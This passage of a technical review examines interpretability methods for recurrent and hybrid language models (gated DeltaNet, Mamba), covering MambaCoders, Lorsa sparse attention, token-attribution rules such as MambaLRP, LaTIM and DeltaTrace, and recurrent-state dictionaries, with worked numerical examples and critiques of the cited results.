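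Transformer graphs also leave out why a head attends where it does. But before the softmax, an attention score depends on only one query and one key, so a researcher can study it as an interaction between features at two tokens. In gated DeltaNet, the weight between two tokens 1,000 positions apart depends on the gates, write strengths and keys of 1,000 tokens.

The delta rule does offer a way to bring the erasure back into view. Cerruti and colleagues describe it as writing only a residual, the part of the new value that the memory doesn't already predict. If $u_t$ stands for what the layer actually writes at token $t$, gated DeltaNet becomes

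$$u_t = \beta_t \Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} \gamma_{ti}\,(k_i^{\top}k_t)\, u_i\Big), \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \gamma_{ts}\,(q_t^{\top}k_s)\, u_s$$

where $\gamma_{ts}$ is the product of the gates after token $s$ up to token $t$, and equals one when $s = t$. Yang and colleagues write out this substitution for the older DeltaNet, which has no decay, and extend it to include the gates so that gated DeltaNet trains efficiently. The readout now has the simple weights of the TransformerLens formula, but they apply to the corrected writes $u_s$ and no longer to the values. In the example, $u_1 = v_1$ and $u_2 = v_2 - 0.8\,v_1$. The first value reaches the output by two routes, directly with weight 1 and through the second write with weight $0.8 \times (-0.8) = -0.64$. They add up to 0.36 as before.

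A graph with a node for each write could show the erasure as a negative path through token 2. With the keys, queries and gates frozen, all of its edges would still be linear. It would show where the layer removed the first value, but the features that gave token 2 its key would still have no edge of their own. To explain the key, one could study the overlap $k_1^{\top}k_2$ as an interaction between features at the two tokens, as researchers do with attention scores. The graph would be large, because a text of $T$ tokens has about $T^2/2$ possible connections between writes in every head, and a value can take many routes through them.

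Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, a method for attributing a model's response to the words of its prompt, take a different approach and freeze nothing. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the words under study masked, then divide the change in each operation's output among the changes in its inputs. For the output gate, with $n$ as the normalised readout and $g$ as the gate vector, the rule is

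$$\Delta(n \odot g) = \bar{g} \odot \Delta n + \bar{n} \odot \Delta g$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs and a bar denotes their average. Suppose that in one channel the readout rises from 1 to 3 and the gate from 0.2 to 0.8. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The rule assigns 1.0 of this increase to the readout and 1.2 to the gate, whereas a frozen gate would get no credit at all. The method has a similar exact rule for the root-mean-square normalisation.

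For the recurrence, Liang and colleagues propagate the changes in values, keys, queries and both gates through every update. When several inputs to an operation change, there is no unique way to divide the change in its output among them, so they calculate the division twice, exchanging the roles of the two runs, and average the results. If the two runs of the example differ only in the write strength of token 2, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and $v_2$ is zero in both, the output changes by $-0.64\,v_1$. The rule quantifies the hidden erasure by assigning this whole change to token 2's write strength.

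Unlike an attribution graph, *DeltaTrace* explains the difference between two runs, so its scores depend on what the experimenter used as the mask. Its equal split between inputs that change together is a convention. It also scores input words rather than features. Combining its rules with transcoders would require activations from both runs at every node. A feature's incoming edges would then add up to the change in its value before the threshold, whereas in a standard graph they add up to the value itself.

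## Can a transcoder replace a whole recurrent block?

A transcoder can only partly replace a recurrent block, because it processes one token at a time and the block's output also depends on earlier tokens. It can reproduce only as much of that output as can be predicted from the current token's vector. Replacing the whole block is still attractive for pure Mamba models, which have no separate MLP to replace. For softmax attention, researchers have built a different substitute that does use earlier tokens, and much of its design would suit recurrent layers.

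### MambaCoders

Ruggeri (2026), in *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, trained transcoders on whole Mamba blocks and called them MambaCoders. Each one learns to predict what a block adds to the residual stream from what enters the block:

$$\text{MC}^{(l)}\big(x_t^{(l)}\big) \approx \text{MambaBlock}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $l$ numbers the layer and $t$ the token. The block has access to every token up to $t$, but the MambaCoder receives only the vector at $t$.

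One of Ruggeri's two formulas for tracing influence applies when one MambaCoder feature $i$ affects a later feature $i'$ at the same token. It is the standard transcoder formula, $z_i\,(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'} \cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i})$, which covers only the direct route through the residual stream. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a more reliable version for transformers, which adds the routes through the layers in between and holds their nonlinear parts constant.

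To trace influence between tokens, Ruggeri goes back to the original Mamba block, writes its recurrence as a sum over past tokens, and treats each channel $c$ as a small attention head. Channel $c$ at token $s$ contributes

$$C_t^{(c)} \Big(\prod_{j=s}^{t} \bar{A}_j\Big) \bar{B}_s\; x_s[c]\; f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}[c]$$

to feature $i'$ at token $t$. Here $C_t$ is the query, $\bar{B}_s$ is the key scaled by the step size, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the decay at token $j$.

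This formula skips the convolution before the recurrence and the gate after it. Ruggeri includes them as rescaling factors, each the ratio of the activation after the operation to the activation before it:

$$\gamma_{\text{conv}} = \frac{\text{activation after convolution}}{\text{activation before convolution}}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{gate}} = \frac{\text{activation after gate}}{\text{activation before gate}}$$

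Ruggeri multiplies the traced feature vector by both factors, channel by channel. For the gate, the ratio is the gate's value, so this amounts to freezing the gate. He calls the treatment of the convolution a "brute approximation" and expects it to hold when the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens.

The approximation attributes content from neighbouring tokens to the current token. Suppose the raw value in one channel is 2 at the previous token and 0.1 at the current one, and the convolution weights them by 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 1.81, but the current token contributed only 0.01 of it. The rescaling factor is 18.1, which assigns the entire 1.81 to the current token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found evidence of such a shift in a trained Mamba model, where the convolutions in layer 39 appear to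 move names one position forward. The approximation is avoidable because the convolution is linear and one can trace through it exactly.

### The "hunger" circuit

Ruggeri tested the method on a four-layer pure Mamba model he trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited", "glad" and "happy". Given "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", its top prediction is "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activates strongly on the last token.

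He then artificially activated the feature on the short prompt, which changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". He also generated stories from "Once Upon a Time" with and without the feature. In the four pairs he shows, the ordinary stories are about playing outside, friends, skipping and a garden, while the altered ones turn to dinner, baking, eating and a kitchen. In a three-dimensional map of the model's token embeddings, the feature's decoder vector points into a cluster that includes "fork", "bowl", "eat" and "delicious".

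Tracing the feature backwards on the longer prompt gave a single path. The embedding of "eat", the fourth token, passes through channel 920 of layer 0 to the last token, where it activates feature 3498. (Ruggeri numbers layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second.)

The interventions are good evidence that the feature pushes the model towards food. They don't test the path from "eat" to the feature, although Ruggeri describes the whole circuit as causally verified. Testing that path would require removing the contribution of "eat" to channel 920 and measuring whether the feature's activation falls by the predicted amount. The prompt also contains "toasts" and "breakfast", which could supply the same information by other routes. Another useful test would be to switch the feature off on the longer prompt. If "hungry" remained the top prediction, the feature would be sufficient for the effect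 but not necessary.

### What a token-by-token substitute can learn

An MLP is a function of the current token's vector, so a transcoder with enough features can in principle approximate it as closely as one likes. A MambaCoder has an error that no number of features can remove. If $y_t$ is the block's true output, the function of $x_t$ with the smallest squared error is the average output over all contexts that produce the same $x_t$, and the error that remains is the variation around this average:

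$$\text{MC}^{*}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,y_t \mid x_t\,], \qquad \text{minimum error} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert y_t - \mathbb{E}[\,y_t \mid x_t\,] \big\rVert_2^2$$

This is clearest in the first layer, where the input is only the embedding of the current token. The word "so" therefore enters the first block as the same vector in both of Ruggeri's prompts. Suppose one channel of the block's output is 1 when "so" follows a mention of food and 0 otherwise, and one in ten occurrences of "so" follows a mention of food. The best MambaCoder outputs 0.1 for every "so", whether or not food was mentioned before it.

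Replacing every block of a pure Mamba model with a MambaCoder would leave no connection between tokens. The model would predict the same next word after both prompts, because both end in "so". MambaCoders therefore can't form a replacement model on their own. In the hunger circuit, the original layer 0 brought the information about food into the last token's vector, where the MambaCoder in layer 1 could detect it.

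In deeper layers the residual stream contains more context, so a MambaCoder can fit more of the block's output. But a good fit can be misleading. If the block reads information from its recurrent state that the current vector also predicts, the MambaCoder would reproduce the output from that vector. The graph would then show a computation within one token, even though the model read from its recurrent state.

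Ruggeri acknowledges a related ambiguity in the last mixing layer. The block mixes tokens and channels together, so he can't tell which kind of mixing produced a feature there. He considers this minor because most information moves between tokens before the last layer, especially in deeper models. He gives no measurement of this, and his argument doesn't cover the earlier layers, where the error is likely to be largest because they move most of the information.

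He also doesn't report reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of each block the MambaCoders capture. Even a low error wouldn't show that the whole model still behaves like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder matches the output of the part it replaces, from replacement, which is how well the whole substituted model matches the original. Replacement is usually measured by the difference between the two models' output probabilities and by how often they agree on the most likely token. For a pure Mamba model with only MambaCoders, both measures would immediately reveal the missing connection between tokens.

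Scores based on attribution graphs need more care because extra active features can raise them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. One type of transcoder came second on this score despite having the worst reconstruction. It used 452 active features per token, against 360 for the best type, and the additional features gave the graph more paths that avoided error nodes.

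### Checking the attribution formula

The printed formula for tracing between tokens has several slips. It uses $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}[c]$, the entry of the encoder vector for channel $c$. But the encoder vector belongs to the residual stream, and $c$ numbers the block's inner channels. The block has more channels than the residual stream has entries, so for some channels this entry doesn't exist. The missing step is the output projection $W_O$, which maps the channels back into the residual stream. The input has the same problem, because $x_s$ is also a residual-stream vector. With $p_s[c]$ for what actually enters the recurrence, after the input projection, convolution and SiLU, the contribution should be

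$$\big(W_O^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big)[c]\;\, g_t[c]\;\, M_{ts}^{(c)}\;\, p_s[c]$$

where $M_{ts}^{(c)}$ is the unrolled token-to-token weight and $g_t$ is the frozen gate. The gate belongs to token $t$, where the block produces its output, whereas Ruggeri's formula for the rescaling factors labels both of them with the earlier token $s$.

The product of decays also has one factor too many. In his recurrence, a token's write starts to decay at the next token, so the product should start at $s+1$. The extra factor matters most for strong writes, because they come with large step sizes, which also cause more decay. If a step of size 3 leaves 5% of the old content, the formula understates the new write by a factor of 20.

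The released code may handle all this correctly even though the formula doesn't. The hunger circuit depends on correct handling, especially of the projection. Without the projection, the channel ranking would be close to arbitrary, and there would be little reason to single out channel 920.

Even after these corrections, including both MambaCoder features and recurrent channels for one layer in a graph would count that layer's output twice, because both describe the same output. Transformers avoid this problem because attention and the MLP have separate outputs, so edges from both can appear in one graph. One solution for Mamba is to split the recurrence into the current token's own term, $M_{tt}^{(c)}\,p_t[c]$, and the terms from earlier tokens. Clearing the state before each token isolates the current token's term. Apart from the convolution, this term depends only on the current vector,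 so a transcoder could learn it, and the frozen recurrence would account for the earlier tokens' terms.

### Sparse substitutes for softmax attention

Another approach is to give the substitute access to earlier tokens. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) for this purpose in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They start from the premise that a model's own attention heads are often poor units of explanation. A single head can do several jobs; for example, one that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" may also complete acronyms. A job can also be spread over several heads, as they found for about a quarter of the units they extracted.

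Lorsa replaces the heads of an attention layer with thousands of smaller ones. Each Lorsa head $h$ reads one direction $w_v^h$ of the residual stream and writes one direction $w_o^h$, so its activation is a single number:

$$z_t^h = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}^h\,\big(w_v^h \cdot x_s\big), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{h \in \text{Top-}K} z_t^h\, w_o^h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output $\hat{y}_t$. As with a transcoder, training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output. Because $z_t^h$ is a sum over tokens, its terms directly give the contribution of each earlier token.

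He et al. would have preferred simple queries and keys for the Lorsa heads, but performance dropped sharply when they reduced the dimension below that of the original heads. They kept the queries and keys large and shared them within groups of heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the original 32 in each layer. These heads use 256 distinct sets of queries and keys, and 128 heads are active per token. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

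On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. An automated test on the smaller Pythia-160M scored the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features in 24 layer-by-layer comparisons. Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three, and about the same in the rest.

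The evidence on fidelity is weaker. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, an unofficial summary of the paper's conference version, reports a slightly higher reconstruction error for Lorsa than for an SAE with the same budget. Some gap is unsurprising, since an SAE takes as input the activation it has to reproduce. He and colleagues also found that the errors of Lorsa and SAEs tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions, so both methods may miss the same parts of the computation. Most Lorsa heads never became active. In the conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an early success in making an entire toy transformer sparse.

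The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, combined it with MLP transcoders and calls the result a Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has offered attribution graphs from one such model since April 2026 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). The graphs are for Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with softmax attention in all 28 layers. The replacement model has about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active per token, according to Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*.

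In these graphs, each active Lorsa head is its own node. A feature $i$ at token $s$ influences the head by $A_{ts}^h\, z_i\,(w_v^h \cdot f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i})$, and the head influences a later feature $i'$ by $z_t^h\,(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'} \cdot w_o^h)$. Both dot products are the same for every prompt.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* also describes query-key tracing, which lists the features, and pairs of features, that made a head attend from one token to another. This addresses the gap that Ameisen and colleagues illustrated with "Aunt Sally". It works because the query and the key are each a sum over features. Leaving aside position encoding, normalisation and error terms, the score is

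$$q_t^{\top} k_s = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(t)} z_j^{(s)}\, \big(W_Q f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\big)^{\top} \big(W_K f_{\text{dec}}^{\,j}\big)$$

with one term for each pair of a feature at token $t$ and a feature at token $s$. Neuronpedia's announcement doesn't report how often the Qwen3 substitute agrees with the original model, so the completeness of the graphs is not yet evidence of their accuracy.

Changing the model itself can also simplify its attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. Explaining 90% of an average edge in the attribution graph then required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the graphs describe the retrained model, so they are of limited use for understanding the original.

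### What a recurrent version would need

The library that OpenMOSS uses for this work, *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), supports Lorsa and cross-layer transcoders, among other designs, but its documentation names none for recurrent layers. The basic structure would transfer well to Mamba-2 and gated DeltaNet. In both, the update acts on the keys' side of the recurrent state and treats every value channel alike, so each column of the state evolves independently of the others. A sparse recurrent unit $m$ would need just one column, $h_t^m$:

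$$h_t^m = A_t\, h_{t-1}^m + \beta_t k_t\,\big(w_v^m \cdot x_t\big), \qquad z_t^m = q_t^{\top} h_t^m, \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{m \in \text{Top-}K} z_t^m\, w_o^m$$

Here $A_t$ contains the decay and, in gated DeltaNet, the erasure. Large groups of units could share keys, queries and gates, as Lorsa heads share queries and keys. Memory use looks manageable. With 16,384 units and keys of length 128, the state would have about 2.1 million numbers per layer, twice as many as a recurrent layer of MiniMax-01 has. The original Mamba would be harder to imitate because each of its channels has its own decay.

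The design would have to change to handle the output gate. In the original layer, the gate scales each channel differently at each token, so the direction of the output can change with the text. A unit with a fixed output direction can't reproduce that change. One could give each unit its own gate, a single number computed from the current token, which would scale the unit's output without changing its direction. Each unit would also need a convolution, and perhaps a SiLU, for its values. Simpler units would be easier to trace but would probably have larger errors.

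The researcher would also have to choose between copying the original layer's keys, queries and gates and training new ones. Copying them guarantees that the substitute moves information between the same tokens, but does not explain where they come from. New ones might be more interpretable, but the effect of small errors in the decay grows with distance. If the true decay is 0.995 per token and the substitute learns 0.99, a write retains 0.7% of its strength after 500 tokens instead of 8.2%. A test on short texts could miss this. He et al. trained Lorsa on texts of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama, and a recurrent substitute would need testing at much greater lengths.

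Token-to-token weights could be easier to explain in Mamba-2 and lightning attention than in softmax attention in one respect. Once the activation functions on the queries and keys are frozen, the sum over feature pairs accounts for the weight itself, apart from the decay, whereas in softmax attention it accounts only for the score before the softmax. Gated DeltaNet lacks this advantage because of its erasures. A substitute would have to represent these too, for instance with a node for each unit's corrected write.

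## Why is it hard to tell which earlier token a recurrent state's content came from?

The unrolled recurrence is always an exact sum with one term for each token so far. But the sum may have hundreds of small terms that partly cancel, later tokens may have overwritten what earlier ones wrote, and a token's term may carry content that came from other tokens. Several methods nevertheless divide a model's output among its input tokens, and on many tasks they identify the right words. These methods are narrower than circuit tracing because they score only the input words, not the features between input and output.

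### Interference in numbers

A head with 128-dimensional keys has room for at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. Suppose a head of plain linear attention, without decay, has processed 1,000 tokens whose keys and values are random vectors of length one. A query equal to the first key returns

$$o = v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{1000} \big(k_1^{\top}k_i\big)\, v_i$$

The overlap $k_1^{\top}k_i$ of two random unit vectors in 128 dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.088$ and can have either sign. The 999 unwanted terms therefore partly cancel, but their sum still has length about $\sqrt{1000/128} \approx 2.8$. The stored value has length 1, so the interference is almost three times as large as the content the query should retrieve.

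The weight is spread across many tokens. The first token has a weight of 1, but the absolute weights of the others add up to about 70, and covering 90% of the total would take about 650 tokens. Softmax suppresses weak matches like these. If a perfect match scores 10 before the softmax and the random keys score in proportion to their overlaps, the matching token gets about 94% of the attention.

The model may still recover the value, because the interference spreads over all 128 directions. A feature whose encoder vector points along $v_1$ receives 1 from the first token and only about 0.25, positive or negative, from the others combined. In an attribution graph, it would have one strong edge and 999 weak ones. The weak edges' absolute strengths sum to about 5, so a pruning rule that kept 80% of the total edge strength would retain roughly 330 of them, even though removing all 999 would barely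 change the feature.

Real keys and values are not random, which can make attribution harder. If 1,000 tokens each contribute 0.005 in the same direction, they contribute 5 in total, but no single edge looks important. Information about a text's language or topic could plausibly accumulate this way. The total would then be meaningful, but no short list of tokens would explain it.

Decay reduces the interference but also weakens old content. With a decay of 0.99 per token, the interference settles at a length of about 0.63, while a value from 100 tokens back has shrunk to 0.37.

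Training can reduce the problem considerably. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models to store random key-value pairs and return the value when its key reappeared. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a state of $S$ numbers could return about $S/32$ values. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, which they consider consistent with growing interference rather than a sharp limit. A single DeltaNet layer with a state as large as in their language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens.

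Ordinary language-model training doesn't reliably produce this ability. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared four recurrent designs with softmax attention at about 340 million parameters. They measured loss on the second occurrence of rare tokens, where it came at least 512 tokens after the first and followed the same word. The recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so they gave the correct token roughly half the probability that the softmax model did. In such cases, the recurrent state may retain little usable content from the earlier token to attribute.

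### Overwritten and merged content

With the delta rule, two exact sums for the same output can credit different tokens. Suppose a text states the same fact twice, so that two tokens write the same value $v$ under the same key, with full write strength and no decay. The second token erases the first copy and writes an identical one, so the sum over values gives the first token a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. The sum over corrected writes reverses these weights, because $v$ is already in the state when the second token arrives and the correction is zero. Deleting either token alone leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test would credit neither. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. A softmax head with equal scores for the two tokens would split the credit evenly.

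Information from different tokens merges both in the recurrent state and in the layers below it. In Mamba-2, two writes under the same key add up, so an entry of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 4 and 1, and the state alone doesn't show which. A researcher who has recorded every write can tell, but the model's later layers have only the sum.

In deeper layers, the value written at a position already mixes content from earlier positions, so content traced to position 40 may have come from a word before it. Information can also travel between two tokens 1,000 positions apart by about 500,000 routes through three successive layers. Transformers have just as many routes, but sharp attention patterns give most of them almost no weight. Dense recurrent weights leave small contributions on many routes, so a path traced through several recurrent layers can split into a huge number of small branches.

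### Rules for dividing the credit

The simplest attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient, the sensitivity of the output to that input. These products add up to the output in a linear model with no constant terms, but not in Mamba. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traced the failure to the SiLU activation, the recurrence and the output gate. The paper's method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and requires every layer to conserve the total.

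MambaLRP handles SiLU and the recurrence as a frozen attribution graph does, by holding the sigmoid factor, decays, keys and queries constant. The output gate needs a different rule because the readout and the gate both depend on the input. If the readout is 3 and the gate is 0.8, the output is 2.4, but the gradient method assigns 2.4 to each factor, for a total of 4.8. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant, so each factor gets 1.2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried freezing one factor, as a graph with a frozen gate would, and found that halving gave better explanations.

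*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) calculates a vector $T_t(x_s)$ for each layer, in both versions of Mamba. This vector is the part of the layer's output at token $t$ that came from token $s$. The convolution mixes several tokens before the SiLU, and the SiLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the SiLUs. LaTIM still applies SiLU to each token's part separately. In the earlier example, where parts of 1.5 and 0.5 make up a raw value of 2, it assigns 1.23 and 0.31. These add up to 1.54, whereas the frozen sigmoid's shares add up to the true output of 1.76.

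In a 48-layer Mamba-2, LaTIM's approximation error rose from 0.21 in the first 16 layers to 0.57 in the last 16. Pitorro and Treviso removed this error by retraining the model without this activation. This hardly changed the model's translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale) or the accuracy of the explanations. The frozen rule should make the sum exact without retraining.

To turn each vector into a single score, LaTIM uses either its length or a proximity measure:

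$$\text{score}(s \to t) \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_t \rVert_1 - \lVert y_t - T_t(x_s) \rVert_1\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the layer's output and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The measure estimates how much smaller the output would be without token $s$. It works poorly when large contributions cancel. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a one-dimensional output of 1. Removing the first would leave −2, and removing the second would leave 3. Both are further from zero than 1, so both tokens score 0. Scoring each token by the length of its contribution gives 3 and 2, but loses the signs.

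*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) presents FlashTrace, which applies the same measure to transformers and to whole passages of output. A model that reasons before answering draws its answer mainly from its own reasoning, so a standard method can miss much of the relevant input. On one retrieval example, the share it recovered fell from 26% to 9% when the model reasoned first. To address this, FlashTrace first scores all the tokens before the answer, then makes a second pass that traces the reasoning back to the prompt, weighting the reasoning tokens by their scores. The benefit of the second pass is less clear than Pan and colleagues suggest. On a set of multi-step questions, it improved one faithfulness measure from 0.209 to 0.205 and worsened the other from 0.127 to 0.128 (lower is better for both).

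DeltaTrace, the two-run method introduced earlier for its treatment of hidden erasures, masks prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence token. Liang and colleagues keep the model's response fixed and measure how much its log-probability $F$ changes. Each token receives a signed score $A_i$, and the scores add up to this change:

$$\Delta F = F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{masked}} = \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i$$

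The vector $\Delta e_i$ is the change in the token's embedding between the two runs, and $m_i$ holds the slopes that the method passes back to that embedding. Each slope is taken between two points, rather than being a gradient at one point. If the input to SiLU goes from 0 in the masked run to 2 in the original, the slope is $1.76/2 = 0.88$, which equals the frozen sigmoid factor. The rule for gates gives each factor half the credit when both start from zero. MambaLRP's rules for SiLU and the gate are therefore DeltaTrace's rules with zero as the reference.

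The methods differ most in the recurrence, where DeltaTrace lets changes in keys, queries and gates receive credit. For the decay step, it uses two equally valid expansions:

$$\Delta(\alpha S) = \alpha_1\,\Delta S + S_0\,\Delta\alpha = \alpha_0\,\Delta S + S_1\,\Delta\alpha$$

The subscript 1 marks the original run and 0 the masked one. Suppose a number in the state rises from 1 to 3 and the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises their product by 2.2. The gate's share of this increase is 0.4 under one expansion and 1.2 under the other, so DeltaTrace assigns it the average, 0.8.

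| Step | MambaLRP | LaTIM | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU on the values | Frozen sigmoid factor | SiLU of each token's part | Slope between the two runs |
| Keys, queries and decays | Frozen | Frozen | Credit for their changes |
| Output gate | Half of the credit | Frozen | Credit for its change |
| Total of the contributions | Output score, apart from constant offsets | Layer's output, approximately | Change in the response's log-probability |

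### Do the scores find the right words?

Most tests of attribution methods remove words in order of their scores. If the scores are right, the output should change faster when the highest-ranked words are removed first than when the lowest-ranked are. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the gap between the output curves for these two orders. On film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.25, a simpler form of relevance propagation 0.96, and a method based on the implicit attention matrices of Ali and colleagues 0.63. The plain gradient method scored −0.11, no better than random scores.

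The rule for the recurrence contributed most. With a 130-million-parameter model on the same reviews, the full method scored 1.98, compared with 0.58 without the recurrence rule, 1.72 without the gate rule, and 1.94 without the SiLU rule. Freezing the recurrent weights therefore seems to work well for crediting words, even though it hides the influence of gates and keys. The researchers also hid a passkey at eleven depths in repetitive text, and MambaLRP's top-ranked tokens matched its position. This is an easy case because the evidence is a single short passage among irrelevant sentences.

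Pitorro and Treviso used tasks with known answers. They trained 13-million-parameter models to copy strings of 50 tokens, so a good heatmap should link each copied token to its source. On Mamba-2, LaTIM reached an average precision of 0.86 (1 is perfect), against 0.49 for the implicit attention matrices. On the original Mamba, LaTIM's best variant reached only 0.47, and MambaLRP reached 0.22. MambaLRP's low score doesn't contradict the deletion tests, because Pitorro and Treviso took the heatmaps from the one layer in which copying happens, which suits a layer-by-layer method better than one designed to explain the whole model.

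LaTIM's accuracy depends heavily on which layers it uses. A translation test on a 130-million-parameter Mamba compared LaTIM and MambaLRP scores with human word alignments between German and English. LaTIM's error rate was 0.46 in the best single layer, but a variant that combined all layers had an error rate of 0.68, worse than MambaLRP's 0.50. Choosing the best layer requires the correct alignment, which researchers usually don't have.

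These are pure Mamba models. The best evidence for a current hybrid comes from Liang and colleagues' evaluation of DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, which covers 13 tasks and 1,243 examples. DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by the other. DeltaTrace has an advantage in this comparison because the deletion test masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that defines DeltaTrace's reference.

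Recall is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on masking. It measures how much of the marked evidence is included when a fixed share of the text is selected, starting with the highest-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, an example counts only if the selection includes every supporting sentence.

| Task | Share of text selected | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B |
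|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two queried keys | 10% | 71.94% | 52.92% | 67.24% |
| Four queried keys | 10% | 54.18% | 38.56% | 47.16% |
| Eight queried keys | 10% | 14.63% | 10.72% | 13.59% |
| Eight values of one key | 10% | 26.36% | 22.27% | 25.19% |
| Tracking a variable through two assignments | 10% | 94.20% | 67.80% | 93.81% |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 95.83% | 58.33% | 85.42% |

The HotpotQA result is impressive but comes from only 48 examples, of which DeltaTrace got 46 right and FlashTrace 28. FlashTrace may also be a weak baseline for this task. On Qwen3-8B, a pure transformer, it reached 75.00%, while an older relevance method, AttnLRP, reached 87.50% and narrowly beat DeltaTrace. On the hybrid, Liang and colleagues compare DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace, whose rule was designed around softmax attention.

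With eight queried keys, DeltaTrace did little better than chance, since a random 10% of the tokens would recover 10% of the evidence on average. It also did worse than FlashTrace on both deletion measures for this task. Recurrence alone can't explain the low recall, because recall was just as low on the pure transformer. The 10% limit may be part of the cause, since even a perfect ranking can't recover all eight key sentences if they take up more than a tenth of the text.

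DeltaTrace had higher recall on the hybrid than on the transformer in all eleven tasks with marked evidence, so the recurrent layers didn't visibly hinder attribution to earlier words. But a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use softmax attention, and the model may retrieve the evidence mainly through those. The tests don't show how much it retrieves through each type of layer. Both models also scored the same stored responses, which Pan and colleagues had generated with Qwen3-8B, so the hybrid's results are for text that another model wrote.

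### From words to features

Even a useful word score may give little information about the computation. In the "hunger" circuit, a high score for "eat" would mean that the word made "hungry" more likely. The score could be the same whether the influence passed through feature 3498, through several other features, or through a direct route to the output. A circuit has to distinguish these possibilities, because switching off a feature would have a different effect in each case.

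In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the model has to answer a question about "the author of the play". DeltaTrace can show that both names and the description of the role affected the response, and whether each supported or opposed it. It doesn't identify a feature for playwrights or show where the model matched the role to the name. Features learned from the recurrent state might provide some of that information.

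Pan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using token attribution to find the relevant parts of a long prompt with little compute, then tracing features only within those parts. This would work best when the evidence is concentrated in a few places. They report that FlashTrace can miss key evidence when many tokens each contribute a little, which is the pattern that interference produces in a recurrent state. With eight queried keys, a graph restricted to DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens would omit about 85% of the evidence before feature tracing began.

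## Can the recurrent state itself be broken into features?

The evidence so far suggests that the recurrent state can be only partly broken into features. WriteSAE, a method that Young published in May 2026, approximates a recurrent state as a sum of a few learned matrices. In some models, replacing what a layer writes at a token with one of these matrices changes the output less than removing the write does. But the learned matrices differ from one training run to the next, and a simpler method does equally well on gated DeltaNet. No one has yet connected the matrices to features elsewhere in the model.

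### A dictionary of matrices

An SAE trained on the residual stream learns a set of vectors, called its dictionary. In Qwen3.5, the state of a gated DeltaNet head is a 128 by 128 matrix, and its write $k_t v_t^{\top}$ has the same shape. A dictionary vector can't replace this write because it doesn't specify a key. A vector that represents Paris could supply the value, but a later query retrieves that value only if the query matches the key under which the layer stored it.

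One way around this is to flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each element can then be any 128 by 128 matrix, and may mix up to 128 separate writes. Young instead restricts the elements to rank one, so that each is a single outer product like the model's own writes:

$$S_t \approx \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}32} a_i\, w_i v_i^{\top}$$

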